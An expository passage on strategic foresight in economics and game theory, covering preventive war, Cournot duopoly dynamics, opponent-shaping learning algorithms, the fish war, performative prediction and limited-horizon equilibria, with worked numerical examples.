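
If the declining country fights today, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. The most it can hope for from peace follows from an argument in Powell (2006), *War as a Commitment Problem*. The rising country can give up the whole prize today. From tomorrow, however, it could get 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 by fighting, so it will never accept less than that, and no promise to do so is credible. This leaves at most 4 of the 10 for the declining country. Peace is therefore worth at most

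1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6.

Since 6 is more than 4.6, the declining country attacks. In Fearon's own version, the rising country sets the terms in each period and offers only enough to prevent a war, so peace is worth even less to the declining country, at most 2.8. Fearon stresses that neither side is mistaken about anything. The declining country fears the peace that it will have to accept later, not a later attack by its rival.

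Now suppose both countries hold the balance of power fixed. The declining country still expects 6 from a war, and the other expects 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2. Any division that gives the declining country between 0.6 and 0.8 per period is better for both than fighting, so they might agree on 0.7. Next period the balance shifts, the rising country demands new terms, and they might agree on 0.3. They avoid war and together get 10 instead of 8. But the rising country gets 6.6, and the declining country gets 0.7 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.4, less than the 6 it expected from fighting.

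A slower shift in power gives the rising country more time to compensate its rival. Suppose that the declining country's chance of winning falls by 0.1 a period and reaches 0.3 after four periods. If it receives the whole prize for those four periods and 0.4 per period afterwards, peace is worth about 6.06 to it, just more than the 6 it expects from war. If the fall took three periods, the most it could get from peace would be about 5.6, and it would fight. Foresight therefore leads to war here only when power shifts quickly compared with the cost of fighting, which is also Powell's general condition. Fearon adds that the rising country may want to give away some of its new strength to avoid an attack, and he suggests that this explains why European powers that gained territory often let their rivals gain some too.

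Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. If that is even roughly right, leaders deciding whether to go to war didn't treat the balance of power as fixed. Fearon is more cautious about 1914, when he thinks the fear of decline probably contributed to the war without being enough to cause it. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, which made them readier to risk a war, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia.

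*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) raises a different difficulty. In the models of Fearon and Powell, a rising country has every reason to wait until it is stronger, but Monteiro and Debs regard Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak, rising countries that went to war anyway. Holding power fixed would not explain these cases either. If both sides expect the balance of power to last and agree on what it is, some division of the prize is always better for both than a costly war. The assumption therefore rules out shifting power as a cause of war, whichever side attacks.

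## When players' own moves change the game

A warming sea shrinks a fish stock whatever the boats do, so a boat owner who ignores the warming has only made a bad forecast. But fishing also shrinks the stock, and an owner who ignores that effect misjudges the consequences of today's catch, which leaves fewer fish to breed. The same problem arises with rival firms, because what they do next depends partly on what their competitors do now.

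### Firms that answer last period's output

In *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* (1838), the French mathematician Augustin Cournot imagined two owners of identical springs who supply the same market. Each owner in turn takes the other's sales as fixed and chooses the most profitable quantity to sell.

In the earlier market, production costs nothing and the price is the market's size minus total output. If the size stays at 120, each firm's best response is to produce half of what the other firms leave of that 120. When two firms start at 0 and adjust at the same time, each produces 60, then 30, 45, 37.5 and 41.25, and they settle at 40, where each earns 1,600. In Cournot's version the owners take turns, which gives the same numbers. The first produces 60, the second answers with 30, the first cuts back to 45, and so on, in what he called "a series of reactions,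 constantly declining in amplitude".

Each firm's forecast is wrong at every step on the way to equilibrium. When both produce 60, each expects the other to stay there and cuts its own output to 30, but the other does the same. Each error is half the size of the last, so two firms still converge to equilibrium.

With three firms, output doesn't settle. If each produces 20, each sees that the other two leave 80 and moves to 40. Total output is then 120 and the price is zero. Each firm now sees that the others leave only 40, so it goes back to 20, and the cycle repeats forever. Each firm earns 1,200 in one period and nothing in the next, an average of 600, while at the equilibrium output of 30 it would earn 900 every period.

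Four firms do even worse. Their equilibrium output is 24 each, but if they all start at 23, they move to 25.5, then 21.75, 27.4 and 18.9, getting further from 24 at every step. At the eighth adjustment they all produce nothing. After that they alternate between producing 60 each, which drives the price to zero, and producing nothing.

The economist Theocharis published this result in 1960, and Palander had found it before him. It follows from adding up the firms' best responses. If n firms produce a total of Q this period, next period they produce

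(120n − (n − 1)Q)/2,

so the distance between the total and its equilibrium value is multiplied each period by −(n − 1)/2. That is −0.5 for two firms, −1 for three and −1.5 for four. (It doesn't matter if the firms start with different outputs, because the differences between them halve every period.) The factor grows with n because each firm reacts to a glut as if it were the only one reacting, and the more firms there are, the more they overcorrect.

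*On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) proves that if price falls linearly as output rises, firms that adjust at the same time always end up either in equilibrium or in a two-period cycle, even if their costs differ.

Slower adjustment can restore stability. If each firm moves only a fraction s of the way to its best response, the factor becomes

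1 − s(n + 1)/2,

which lies between −1 and 1 as long as s is less than 4/(n + 1). Four firms therefore settle down if they move less than 80 per cent of the way. At 40 per cent the factor is zero, and four firms that start at 23, with 25.5 as their best response, move up by 1 and reach 24 at once. With 19 firms, s has to be below 20 per cent. *Nash Equilibrium and Robust Stability in Dynamic Games* (2010) studies a more general version, in which each firm's output is a weighted average of a past output and its best response to what it expects from the others.

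Taking turns works too, for any number of firms. If four firms start at 23 and adjust one after another, they move to 25.5, 24.25, 23.6 and 23.3. After a second round, they are all within half a unit of 24.

Under both remedies, firms still expect their rivals to repeat their last moves. But slower adjustment is a problem for anyone who justifies the assumption by saying that players do what seems best to them. A firm that believes its forecast has no reason to move only 40 per cent of the way to the output it thinks best, unless changing output is itself costly.

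A better forecaster can also steady the market. *On the stability of the Cournot equilibrium* (2011) mixes Cournot's firms with firms that always produce the equilibrium output, or with rational firms, and lets the shares of each type change over time. Suppose one rational firm in the market of 120 correctly predicts its rivals' next outputs and responds to them. If m of Cournot's firms each produce 1 too much, it produces m/2 too little, and each of the others' next error is −(m − 2)/4 instead of −(m − 1)/2. One such firm can therefore keep up to five of Cournot's firms stable, whereas three or more would be unstable without it. A firm that always produces the equilibrium output does not have this effect, because it does not offset the others' errors.

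### Leading a rival that only follows

Cournot knew that his two owners would do better by agreeing to restrict their output. If each produced 30, each would earn 1,800 instead of 1,600. He thought that only a formal agreement could keep them there, because either owner can gain briefly by producing more. The other's reaction soon lowers his profit, but he does it anyway because people are not free from "error and lack of forethought". In the example, an owner who moves from 30 to 45 earns 2,025 in the first period and 1,687.50 in the next, after his rival has responded, and his profit ends up at 1,600.

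An owner with more forethought could do something else. If he knows that his rival always answers last period's output, he can hold his own output at 60. The rival answers with 30 and stays there. The price is 30, so the leader earns 1,800 a period and the rival 900. If the two firms begin at the equilibrium of 40, the move costs the leader 400 in the first period, because the rival hasn't yet cut back, and gains 200 in every later one. It pays if

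200 · δ/(1 − δ) > 400, or δ > 2/3.

A less patient leader would choose a smaller increase. At δ = 0.5, the best output to switch to and keep is about 47. Any player that cares at all about the future does best by producing more than 40.

The rival expects the leader to produce 60 again, and the leader does. The rival's forecasts are therefore correct in every period, and its output is the best one given those forecasts. Because the rival has no errors to notice, the earlier objection to the assumption, that players would notice their errors and change their method, doesn't apply here. The rival is at a disadvantage because it never considers how the leader would respond if the rival refused to cut back.

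The leader can earn more from such a rival by varying its output in a cycle than by holding it at 60. It first floods the market with 120, which drives the price to zero and earns it nothing that period. The rival responds by producing nothing in the next period, when the leader produces 72 as a monopolist. The leader then produces 48 while the rival returns with only 24, and the cycle starts again. The leader earns an average of 1,920 a period and the rival 384. Schipper (2011), in *Strategic control of myopic best reply in repeated games*, shows that the best strategy against a rival of this type in a Cournot market involves a cycle if the price cannot go below zero. The price floor matters because it limits how much the leader loses when it floods the market.

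One person found nearly the best cycle without being told what they were playing against. In *Rage Against the Machines*, Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008) had people compete for 40 rounds against computers programmed with various learning rules. The market was the one above at nine tenths of the size, with a small production cost. Against a program that responded to the last output, with some random noise added, a participant repeated outputs close to 108, 70, 54 and 42, commenting "tried to trick him" and, after another attempt, "tricked him". This cycle earns an average of 1,520 a round, close to the 1,522 from the best possible four-round cycle, compared with 1,458 for holding output at the leader's level of 54 and 1,296 in equilibrium.

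Participants also learned to lead a program that responded to the average of all past outputs, though this took more patience. The only program they could not exploit copied whichever firm had earned more in the last round. It is protected because it neither forecasts nor optimises. If the leader produces 60 while the copier produces 40, the leader earns more, so the copier moves to 60 and the price drops to zero. First-time players earned less than half as much against it as against the program that chose best responses.

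### Learning programs that hold each other fixed

The same weakness appears in programs that learn by adjusting numerical settings, or *parameters*, such as the chance of sharing after a refusal. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) defines a *naive learner* as one that improves its own parameters while treating the other player's as constant. It makes the small change that would raise its payoff fastest, then repeats this against the other player's new parameters.

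Their alternative, called LOLA, looks one step further. Let x and y be the two players' parameters and V₁ and V₂ their payoffs. A naive first player follows the slope ∂V₁/∂x. A LOLA player assumes that the other is a naive learner with step size η, and follows

∂V₁/∂x + η · (∂V₁/∂y) · (∂²V₂/∂x∂y).

The last factor is the effect of x on the direction in which the other player will move, and the second-to-last is the value of such movement to the first player.

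In the market of 120, where x and y are the firms' outputs, the extra term is η · (−x) · (−1) = ηx. A naive firm with η = 0.5 moves straight to its best response, as Cournot's firms do. When a LOLA firm faces a naive one, the extra term pushes it to produce more than 40, and it settles at 60, the leader's output. Two LOLA firms, each treating the other as a follower, produce 48 each and earn 1,152 each, compared with the 1,600 each that two naive firms would earn. *COLA* (2022) criticizes LOLA players in general as "arrogant" because they expect to shape a naive opponent without having to adapt to the opponent's shaping. That assumption is wrong whenever two LOLA players meet.

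In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA players do much better. Foerster and colleagues used the sharing game with b = 2 and c = 1, but subtracted 2 from every payoff. The discount factor was 0.96, far above the 0.5 needed to make sharing worthwhile against a grim trigger player. Each strategy consisted of five probabilities of sharing, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The table gives average payoffs per round with the 2 added back, so two players who always share get 1 each and two who always refuse get 0.

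| Players | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, naive | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| LOLA, naive | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| LOLA, LOLA | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Two naive learners end up refusing to share almost every time, probably because a strategy of random probabilities seldom rewards sharing enough to make it worthwhile. Each learner responds by sharing less, which gives the other even less reason to share, and neither takes into account that its own behaviour could teach the other to reciprocate. LOLA players mostly learn tit-for-tat, which begins by sharing and then copies the other's last move. A naive learner also gains from playing against a LOLA player, though less than the LOLA player does.

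*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists practical limits of LOLA: it requires knowledge of the other player's learning rule, the derivatives it uses are hard to estimate from play, and it counts only the immediate effect on the other player's next update. Later methods treat the other player's whole learning process as one long game and learn by trial and error how to influence it.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, had a neural network discover its own learning rule, called DUOS. It changes a player's strategy after every 20-round match, using only that player's own payoffs and what it saw in play. When DUOS played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a naive learner, both began by cooperating in about half the rounds. After 50 matches, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9 per cent of rounds and DUOS in 16.4 per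 cent.

The naive learner knew its opponent's exact current strategy, while DUOS could judge only by observed moves, so the naive learner's trouble was not poor information about the present. Lee and colleagues also reran the matches with DUOS playing its final strategy, unchanged, from the first match onwards, and the naive learner then cooperated in only 14.1 per cent of rounds. The final strategy alone had therefore not drawn it into cooperating. DUOS had done so by changing its strategy as play went on, which a naive learner assumes its opponent will not do.

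When DUOS played a copy of itself, both players cooperated in 93.4 per cent of rounds. It was less successful in Chicken, a game in which both players do badly if neither gives way, when the other player was also trying to shape its opponent. In most rounds, neither gave way. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, DUOS did not learn to shape its opponent.

Players may not need a special method for anticipating how others learn. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained neural networks that could read the whole history of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each network played half its games against another learning network and half against simple strategies drawn at random. The networks learned to cooperate with each other, but they ended up refusing to cooperate when they trained only against each other or when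 the researchers told them whom they were facing.

Weis and colleagues explain this in three steps. A network that faces many kinds of opponents learns to work out whom it is playing and adapt during the game. This makes it vulnerable to *extortion*, in which the other player rewards it just enough to keep it cooperating while taking most of the gains. When two networks try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation. The researchers tested the steps separately. A network trained against a frozen adapter learned to extort it, and two extorting networks then became more cooperative when they trained together.

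One of the two training methods they used was a standard one that treats the other player as part of the environment, much as a naive learner does. But the opponent it took as given adapts within the game. Holding an opponent's *rule* fixed can therefore lead to cooperation as long as the rule responds to the player's own moves, as happened in the sharing game against a grim trigger player.

### Taking fish from a stock that grows back

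A player's own moves can matter later because opponents react to them, and also because they can change the state directly. Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, analyse two countries that fish the same waters. In their model, if the fish left after this year's catch amount to y, next year's stock is y to the power α, where α is between 0 and 1. The units are chosen so that the stock would settle at 1 if nobody fished. Each country's satisfaction is the logarithm of its catch, so a 1 per cent increase in its catch adds the same satisfaction whatever the size of the catch.

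Let α = 0.9375 and δ = 0.96, which makes αδ = 0.9. If each country always takes some fixed share of the stock, 1 per cent more fish this year means 1 per cent more catch this year, α per cent more next year, and so on. The total discounted value of the extra fish is

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 10,

of which 1 comes from this year's catch and 9 from later years. A country deciding how to divide the fish that the other leaves therefore gives the two uses weights of 1 and 9, and takes a tenth. If w is the share of the stock that each country takes in equilibrium, then w = (1 − w)/10, and so w = 1/11, or about 9.1 per cent. *Learning Parametric Closed-Loop Policies for Markov Potential Games* (2018) gives the formula for N countries:

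w = (1 − αδ) / [αδ + N(1 − αδ)].

A single manager acting for both countries would take 10 per cent in total, or 5 per cent for each. In equilibrium, the two countries take 18.2 per cent between them. Their stock settles in the long run at about 0.049, compared with 0.206 under joint management, and they land less than half as much fish. They understand how the stock grows and forecast each other's behaviour correctly, but they still overfish because a country that spares a fish has to share its offspring with the other.

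Now suppose a country believes the stock will stay as it is, however much it catches today. It then has no reason to leave any fish. Two such countries would empty the sea in the first year if they had enough boats. Unlike the firms' mistakes in Cournot's market, this one can't be corrected later, because a stock of zero never grows back.

What happens when a country holds the other's behaviour fixed depends on how it describes that behaviour. In equilibrium each expects the other to go on taking the same *share*. Suppose instead that each correctly foresees how the stock grows but expects the other to go on landing the same *tonnage*, however many fish there are. It then believes that all the offspring of a fish it spares will be available to it alone, which gives it the same reason to conserve as a sole owner. The table compares where the stock can come to rest. (The row for a fixed tonnage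 is a calculation from the same model and doesn't come from a published study.)

| What each country expects to stay the same | Its own catch | Stock in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| The stock | All it can get | 0 |
| The other's share of the stock | 9.1% | 0.049 |
| The other's catch in tonnes | 5% | 0.206 |
| Nothing, because one manager decides for both | 5% | 0.206 |

The belief about tonnage is false, because if one country let the stock grow, the other would catch more. But while the stock is steady, both countries land the same amount every year, so neither sees evidence against the belief. The fishery is therefore destroyed under one version of the fixed-parameter assumption, while under another it does as well as it would under the best possible manager.

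Countries that foresee everything can also reach the better outcome if they respond to past catches as well as to the stock. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, studies such strategies in the fish war and gives conditions under which the result is efficient. Suppose both countries take 5 per cent and threaten to go back to 9.1 per cent if either takes more. With the numbers above, the gain from breaking the agreement is equivalent to a single catch 20 per cent larger, but the punishment is equivalent to losing 23 per cent of the catch in every later year, so the threat is easily enough to deter a breach. However, after a breach both countries would rather make a new agreement than carry out the punishment, a difficulty Cave also takes up.

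### Predictions that change what they predict

A prediction can also change what it predicts. If a navigation app predicts a slow trip on some road, drivers avoid that road, and the trip becomes faster. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) study the common practice of handling such changes by retraining. The operator collects data while the current model is in use, fits a new model as if the data would stay the same, puts it into use, and repeats the process.

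Suppose a trip takes 60 − s·x minutes when the app predicts x minutes, and each new prediction equals the last observed time. If s = 0.5 and the first prediction is 0, the later ones are 60, 30, 45 and so on, approaching 40, exactly like the outputs of Cournot's two firms. If s = 1, the predictions can alternate between 20 and 40, as with three firms. If s = 1.5, they move away, as with four firms, from 24, the value at which the prediction and the trip time are equal. A prediction that equals the trip time it leads to, such as 40 when s = 0.5, is an example of a *performatively stable* point, meaning a model that best fits the data its use produces.

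Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how far the data move when the model's parameters change by one unit, γ measures how sharply the model's error rises as its parameters move away from the best fit, and β measures how strongly a change in the data affects the direction in which a refit would move the parameters. For the app's squared errors, γ and β are equal, so the condition is s < 1. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. This ratio plays the same role as the factor k in the earlier bound on how far players lag behind a moving equilibrium. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that retraining isn't guaranteed to converge if the data respond too strongly or the error doesn't have the required shape.

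A stable point may not exist. In one example from Perdomo and colleagues, repeated retraining makes the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever, although the best choice is always to predict one half. This happens, for example, if a road is jammed whenever the predicted chance of a jam is below one half and clear otherwise. The retrained model's prediction is then off by 1 every day, while a constant prediction of one half is off by only one half.

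When retraining converges, it reaches a stable point, which is the best model for the data it produces. Another model might still produce better data. The best model overall is the one with the smallest error once people have responded to it. Perdomo and colleagues show that a stable point and the best model overall are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how much the error can change when the data move by one unit. The two are therefore close together if people hardly respond to the model.

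But the condition for convergence allows quite strong responses, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the single stable point can then be the worst model. For an example with the same mathematics, suppose a newspaper gives a fraction x of a page to chess, and readers' interest in chess is 0.8x because people come to like what they read about. The benefit of the coverage is interest times x, and its cost is x²/2. An editor who takes current interest as given does best to set x equal to it. Starting from a full page, interest is 0.8, so the editor cuts x to 0.8. Interest then falls to 0.64, the editor cuts again, and chess eventually disappears from the paper.

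Each cut looks like an improvement when the editor makes it. The editor expects the first to raise the net benefit from 0.30 to 0.32, but once readers' interest has fallen, the benefit is only 0.19. The net benefit of giving a share x to chess is 0.8x² − 0.5x², or 0.3x², so a full page is the best choice and no space at all is the worst. In this example γ and β are both 1, so retraining converges for any response below 1, while the stable point is the worst choice for any response above 0.5. When the response is between 0.5 and 1, the process settles smoothly on the worst choice, and the editor gets no sign from it that anything is wrong.

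Faster or more reliable convergence would not help the editor. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one reaches a stable point in a broader class of problems, and can do so faster than any guarantee for ordinary retraining allows. Using older data helps for much the same reason that slower adjustment steadies Cournot's firms. In the app example with s = 1, averaging the last two observed times turns the endless cycle of 20 and 40 into 30, 25, 32.5, 31.25 and so on towards 30. This improves the app's result because its stable prediction is also its best one. For the newspaper, the same method still leads to no chess coverage. To find the better choice, the editor would have to raise the coverage while interest is low and see whether readers follow,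 but an editor who believes that readers' interest is fixed would see no reason to try this.

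## Looking a few periods ahead and holding the rest fixed

A fishing country's scientists may be able to forecast the fish stock well for five years but not for fifty. Such a country falls between one that believes the stock never changes and one that foresees its whole future. Several models describe players like this. They differ in how far ahead the players can see, whether their forecasts are right, and what they assume about later periods.

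### Seeing N periods and then assuming constancy

The N-Bounded Foresight Equilibrium of Islah and Light is the closest relative of the fixed-parameter assumption. It describes a large population in which each player has its own state, such as a household's savings, and shocks such as recessions hit everyone. Players plan for an infinite future. For the next N periods, they forecast how the population will be distributed after each possible sequence of shocks, and they assume that the distribution stays constant after that. The equilibrium has three conditions:

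1. Each player's plan is the best one given these forecasts.
2. The population moves over the next N periods as the plans and the shocks imply.
3. The forecasts for those N periods agree with that movement.

When N = 0, the players treat today's distribution as permanent. Islah and Light give the example of someone who knows that a recession may come next year but has no idea how it would affect the exchange rate, and so plans using the current rate. If there are no common shocks and the distribution has stopped changing, the result is a stationary equilibrium. If N is infinite, the players have rational expectations.

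In the earlier example where the benefit of sharing falls from 5 to 4, 3, 2 and 1, a player who holds the benefit fixed at 5 values sharing at 8. A player who sees one period ahead values it at 7. Seeing two periods ahead gives 6.5, three gives 6.25, and four gives the true value, 6.125.

Foresight doesn't always work so smoothly when players affect the state. In the fish war of Levhari and Mirman, each country gives its own catch a weight of 1 and the fish it leaves a weight of W, and in equilibrium it takes 1/(2 + W) of the stock. With the earlier numbers, W is 9 for countries that foresee everything. Suppose instead that both countries know how the stock grows for N years. If they ignore all later years, then

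W = 9 − 9 × 0.9ᴺ.

If they assume that the stock of year N will last forever, however much they catch, then for N of 1 or more

W = 9 + 15 × 0.9ᴺ.

The 15 arises because 1 per cent more of a stock that nobody can use up is worth 25, and 1 per cent more of a real one is worth 10. (The formulas and the table are calculations from Levhari and Mirman's model, not published results.)

| Years foreseen | Each country's catch, later years ignored | Stock in the long run | Each country's catch, stock held fixed later | Stock in the long run |
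|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 34.5% | almost 0 | 4.1% | 0.279 |
| 5 | 17.6% | 0.0015 | 5.0% | 0.203 |
| 10 | 12.7% | 0.012 | 6.2% | 0.139 |
| 20 | 10.1% | 0.034 | 7.8% | 0.079 |
| All | 9.1% | 0.049 | 9.1% | 0.049 |

Both kinds of country approach full foresight as N grows, but from opposite sides. A single manager would take 5 per cent for each country and keep the stock at 0.206. Countries that hold the stock fixed empty the sea if they have no foresight, but catch less than the manager would if they look one year ahead. If they look five years ahead, they fish almost exactly as the manager would, and if they look further, they overfish.

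The plans behind the last two columns keep changing. Countries that see five years ahead intend to catch everything in year five, because they think the stock will be inexhaustible by then. When that year comes, they can see another five years ahead, and they postpone the big catch again. Islah and Light call this a form of time inconsistency. It comes from the moving window of foresight rather than from impatience, and it leads players to keep revising their plans even when nothing unexpected has happened.

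### More foresight, larger errors

Islah and Light also simulated two economies. In the first, a widely used model by Krusell and Smith, households save while productivity switches between high and low. The standard deviation of average capital was 0.265 when households had no foresight, 0.324 with one period and 0.377 with two, compared with 0.483 in an approximation of full foresight. In the second, 1,000 firms build capacity while demand rises and falls. The standard deviation of average capacity was 0.087 with no foresight, 0.093 with one period and 0.101 with two.

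Households that foresee how a recession will move interest rates change their saving in advance, which makes capital and interest rates move more. A more volatile economy is harder to predict, so the average forecast errors rose too:

| Forecast made | Savings, N = 0 | Savings, N = 1 | Capacity, N = 0 | Capacity, N = 1 | Capacity, N = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two periods ahead | 0.671% | 1.324% | 0.355% | 0.420% | 0.509% |
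| Three periods ahead | 0.915% | 1.515% | 0.453% | 0.489% | 0.650% |

The errors must start to shrink at some N, because they vanish under rational expectations. But the simulations stop at two periods of foresight, so they show only the errors rising.

In the savings model, the one-period-ahead error rose from 0.398 per cent at N = 0 to 1.080 per cent at N = 1, which is puzzling. Households with one period of foresight carry out the first step of the plan their forecast is based on, so the second and third conditions should make that forecast exact once the shock is known. Some of the measured error therefore probably comes from approximations in the computation.

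The comparison is also between whole economies. If one household gained foresight while all the others had none, it would barely affect the interest rate, and its forecasts should improve.

### Forecasts that are right as far as they go

Jehiel (1995), in *Limited horizon forecast in repeated alternate games*, had already proposed an equilibrium for two players who look only a limited number of periods ahead. The players take turns to move, and each action stays in place until that player's next turn. For every action it could take now, player i forecasts the next nᵢ moves, including its own. It then picks the action with the highest average payoff over those periods. In equilibrium the forecasts are correct, both for the action the player takes and for those it rejects.

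The players leave out what lies beyond the horizon rather than assuming that anything stays constant. Jehiel proves that an equilibrium always exists, that the forecasts repeat in cycles, and that a better memory of past moves wouldn't change the set of equilibria. He calls an equilibrium *hyperstable* if it remains one for all sufficiently long horizons, and he shows that such equilibria exist.

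Jehiel (1998), in *Learning to Play Limited Forecast Equilibria*, argues that players can learn correct forecasts even if they can't work them out. Each player starts with a finite list of possible forecasting rules and acts on the most plausible one. A rule becomes less plausible when its forecast fails. Players also make occasional mistakes, and as these become very rare, play almost surely settles into one of the equilibria of the 1995 article.

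The mistakes matter because they test forecasts about what would happen after actions the players would not otherwise choose. In the earlier duopoly, a firm that always responded to its rival's last output never learned what the rival would do if the firm refused to cut back, though a single mistake might have shown it.

Jehiel (2003), *Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Learning*, uses a one-person decision problem to show that correct but short forecasts can lead someone to miss the best plan. The person can take 1 and stop, or take 0 and continue. After continuing, the person chooses between 2 followed by at best −0.5, and 0 followed by a choice of 2 or −1. The best plan is to continue, take 0 again and then collect 2.

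Suppose the person sees one period ahead and has played before. They know from experience that after continuing they will take the second 0, but they don't know why. They can't see the step after that, so they give its two payoffs equal chances and expect 0.5. That is less than 1, so they stop.

In the 1995 equilibrium of the sharing game, both players refuse to share whatever the horizon. One player's last move adds the same amount to the other's payoff from sharing as from refusing, so it can't affect which is better. Neither player ever reacts to the other, so a player gains nothing by sharing.

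### How limited foresight can support sharing

*Limited Foresight May Force Cooperation* (Jehiel, 2001) gets the opposite result by making two changes. Forecasts can now depend on what has happened, and a player's view of the payoffs beyond the horizon depends on a random "state of mind". *Repeated Games and Limited Forecasting* (Jehiel, 1998) had already treated players' ideas about the distant future as vague in this way. With these changes, limited foresight may lead to cooperation throughout the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but it can't lead to both players defecting in every period.

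A simplified example, not Jehiel's, shows how this can happen. Let b = 5, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, and let each player see this period and the next. A player's mood about everything later can favour either action by up to 2. If the mood decides what the player does, nobody can forecast the action. So forecasts can be correct only if one action is better by more than 2 over the two periods the player sees.

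| Rule both players follow | Situation | Action the rule requires | Its lead over the other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | Any | Refuse | 1 |
| Grim trigger | After any refusal | Refuse | 1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Both did the same last time | Share | 2.6 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | They did different things | Refuse | 4.6 |

In the third row, sharing brings 4 now and 4 next period, worth 7.6 in total after discounting, while refusing brings 5 now and then nothing. No mood is strong enough to reverse this lead of 2.6. Under constant refusal, however, sharing lowers the player's payoff by only 1, so on some days its mood will make it share, and a forecast of endless refusal will be wrong. Grim trigger fails for the same reason, since its punishment is endless refusal.

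Refusing forever would be an equilibrium in this game if the players were fully foresighted. If the strength of the moods never exceeded 1, constant refusal would be predictable again, and if it could exceed 2.6, win-stay, lose-shift would fail too.

*Three steps ahead* instead studies how much foresight players would come to have if they could choose it. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma of uncertain length, a player with more foresight learns earlier when the game will end. If each player has some chance, not too close to 0 or 1, of observing the other's foresight, then a mixture of players who look one step ahead and players who look three steps ahead is evolutionarily stable, and they cooperate in the early periods. Long foresight doesn't take over, probably because players stop cooperating sooner with an opponent they know has it.

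### Putting a value on what lies beyond

Chess programs look ahead a limited number of moves and then score the positions they reach. Woodford (2018), in *Monetary Policy Analysis when Planning Horizons are Finite*, models households and firms in the same way. A household plans k quarters ahead and judges its wealth at the end of the plan with a *value function*, which it has learned from experience. Each quarter it moves this function part of the way towards its latest estimate:

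new value = old value + γ × (latest estimate − old value).

In a constant environment, the household's value function converges to the correct one. But it doesn't reflect announcements about policy after the horizon, so for those later periods the household holds fixed what it has learned from the past.

A household that sees k quarters ahead assumes that other people plan to the same end point, so whoever acts j quarters from now will look only k − j quarters further. This avoids the circular reasoning of full equilibrium, because we can work out what people with no foresight do, then what people who see one quarter ahead do, and so on, with a single answer at each step.

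Suppose that a central bank promises to keep its interest rate one point below normal. If everybody plans j quarters ahead and the promise lasts at least that long, Woodford's equations for output y and inflation π, both measured relative to normal, become

yⱼ = yⱼ₋₁ + σ(1 + πⱼ₋₁) and πⱼ = κyⱼ + δπⱼ₋₁,

starting from y₀ = σ and π₀ = κσ. The number σ measures how strongly spending responds to interest rates, and κ how strongly prices respond to output. The table uses σ = 1, κ = 0.1 and δ = 0.99, which are illustrative, and shows how much output rises, in per cent, when the bank makes its promise.

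| The low rate lasts | No planning | Planning 4 quarters ahead | Full foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 quarters | 1.0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 9 quarters | 1.0 | 7.2 | 26.2 |

People whose horizon reaches the last quarter of the policy behave exactly as they would under rational expectations. The policy's effect stays bounded with any finite horizon, but under full foresight it grows without limit as the promise gets longer. Many economists find this last prediction implausible and call it the "forward guidance puzzle".

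If the low rate is permanent, the two approaches differ even on the direction in which inflation moves. Under rational expectations, inflation either explodes or eventually settles at a lower level, because the nominal rate is roughly the real rate plus inflation. With any finite horizon, inflation rises, and lengthening the horizon doesn't close the gap because each extra quarter of planning adds to the rise. But if the bank raises its rate strongly enough when inflation goes up, long horizons bring people close to rational expectations. Woodford concludes that economists can use rational expectations as an approximation in that case, but shouldn't trust it when the interest rate is fixed.

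Na and Xie (2023), in *A Behavioral New Keynesian Model of a Small Open Economy*, apply this kind of limited foresight to exchange rates. In their model, forecast errors overshoot, so the pattern of errors changes with the forecast horizon.

Mathematicians and engineers have reached similar models in a different way. Ovanes Petrosian and co-authors have studied games with *dynamic updating*, in which players know the equations of motion and the payoffs only for an interval of fixed length starting now. The interval slides forward with time, and the players solve the game again. Saltari, Semmler and Di Bartolomeo (2021), in *A Nash Equilibrium for Differential Games with Moving-Horizon Strategies*, define an equilibrium for players who can predict the effects of everyone's actions over such an interval. They compute it with *model predictive control*, which engineers use to control machines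 by planning over a short window, taking the first step and planning again.

A player who plans only a few periods ahead loses nothing by it if they put the right value on the state at the end of the plan. *Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games as Receding-Horizon Variational Inequalities* (Benenati and Grammatico, 2026) derives this value exactly for a class of games with linear motion and quadratic costs, and uses it as the final term of each short plan. The value is easy to find in the fish war. Because 1 per cent more fish is worth 10, a country that gives next year's stock x a value of 10 ln x takes 9.1 per cent, the same as it would with an infinite horizon. In most games, though, finding the right value means solving the whole problem.

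### How far must a player look?

A player who only needs to choose today's action may be able to ignore the distant future. Garcia (2004) proves that changing games with discounting and bounded payoffs have a *forecast horizon*, a date beyond which no change in the game's parameters affects the equilibrium choice in the first period. He applies the result to players who share a resource.

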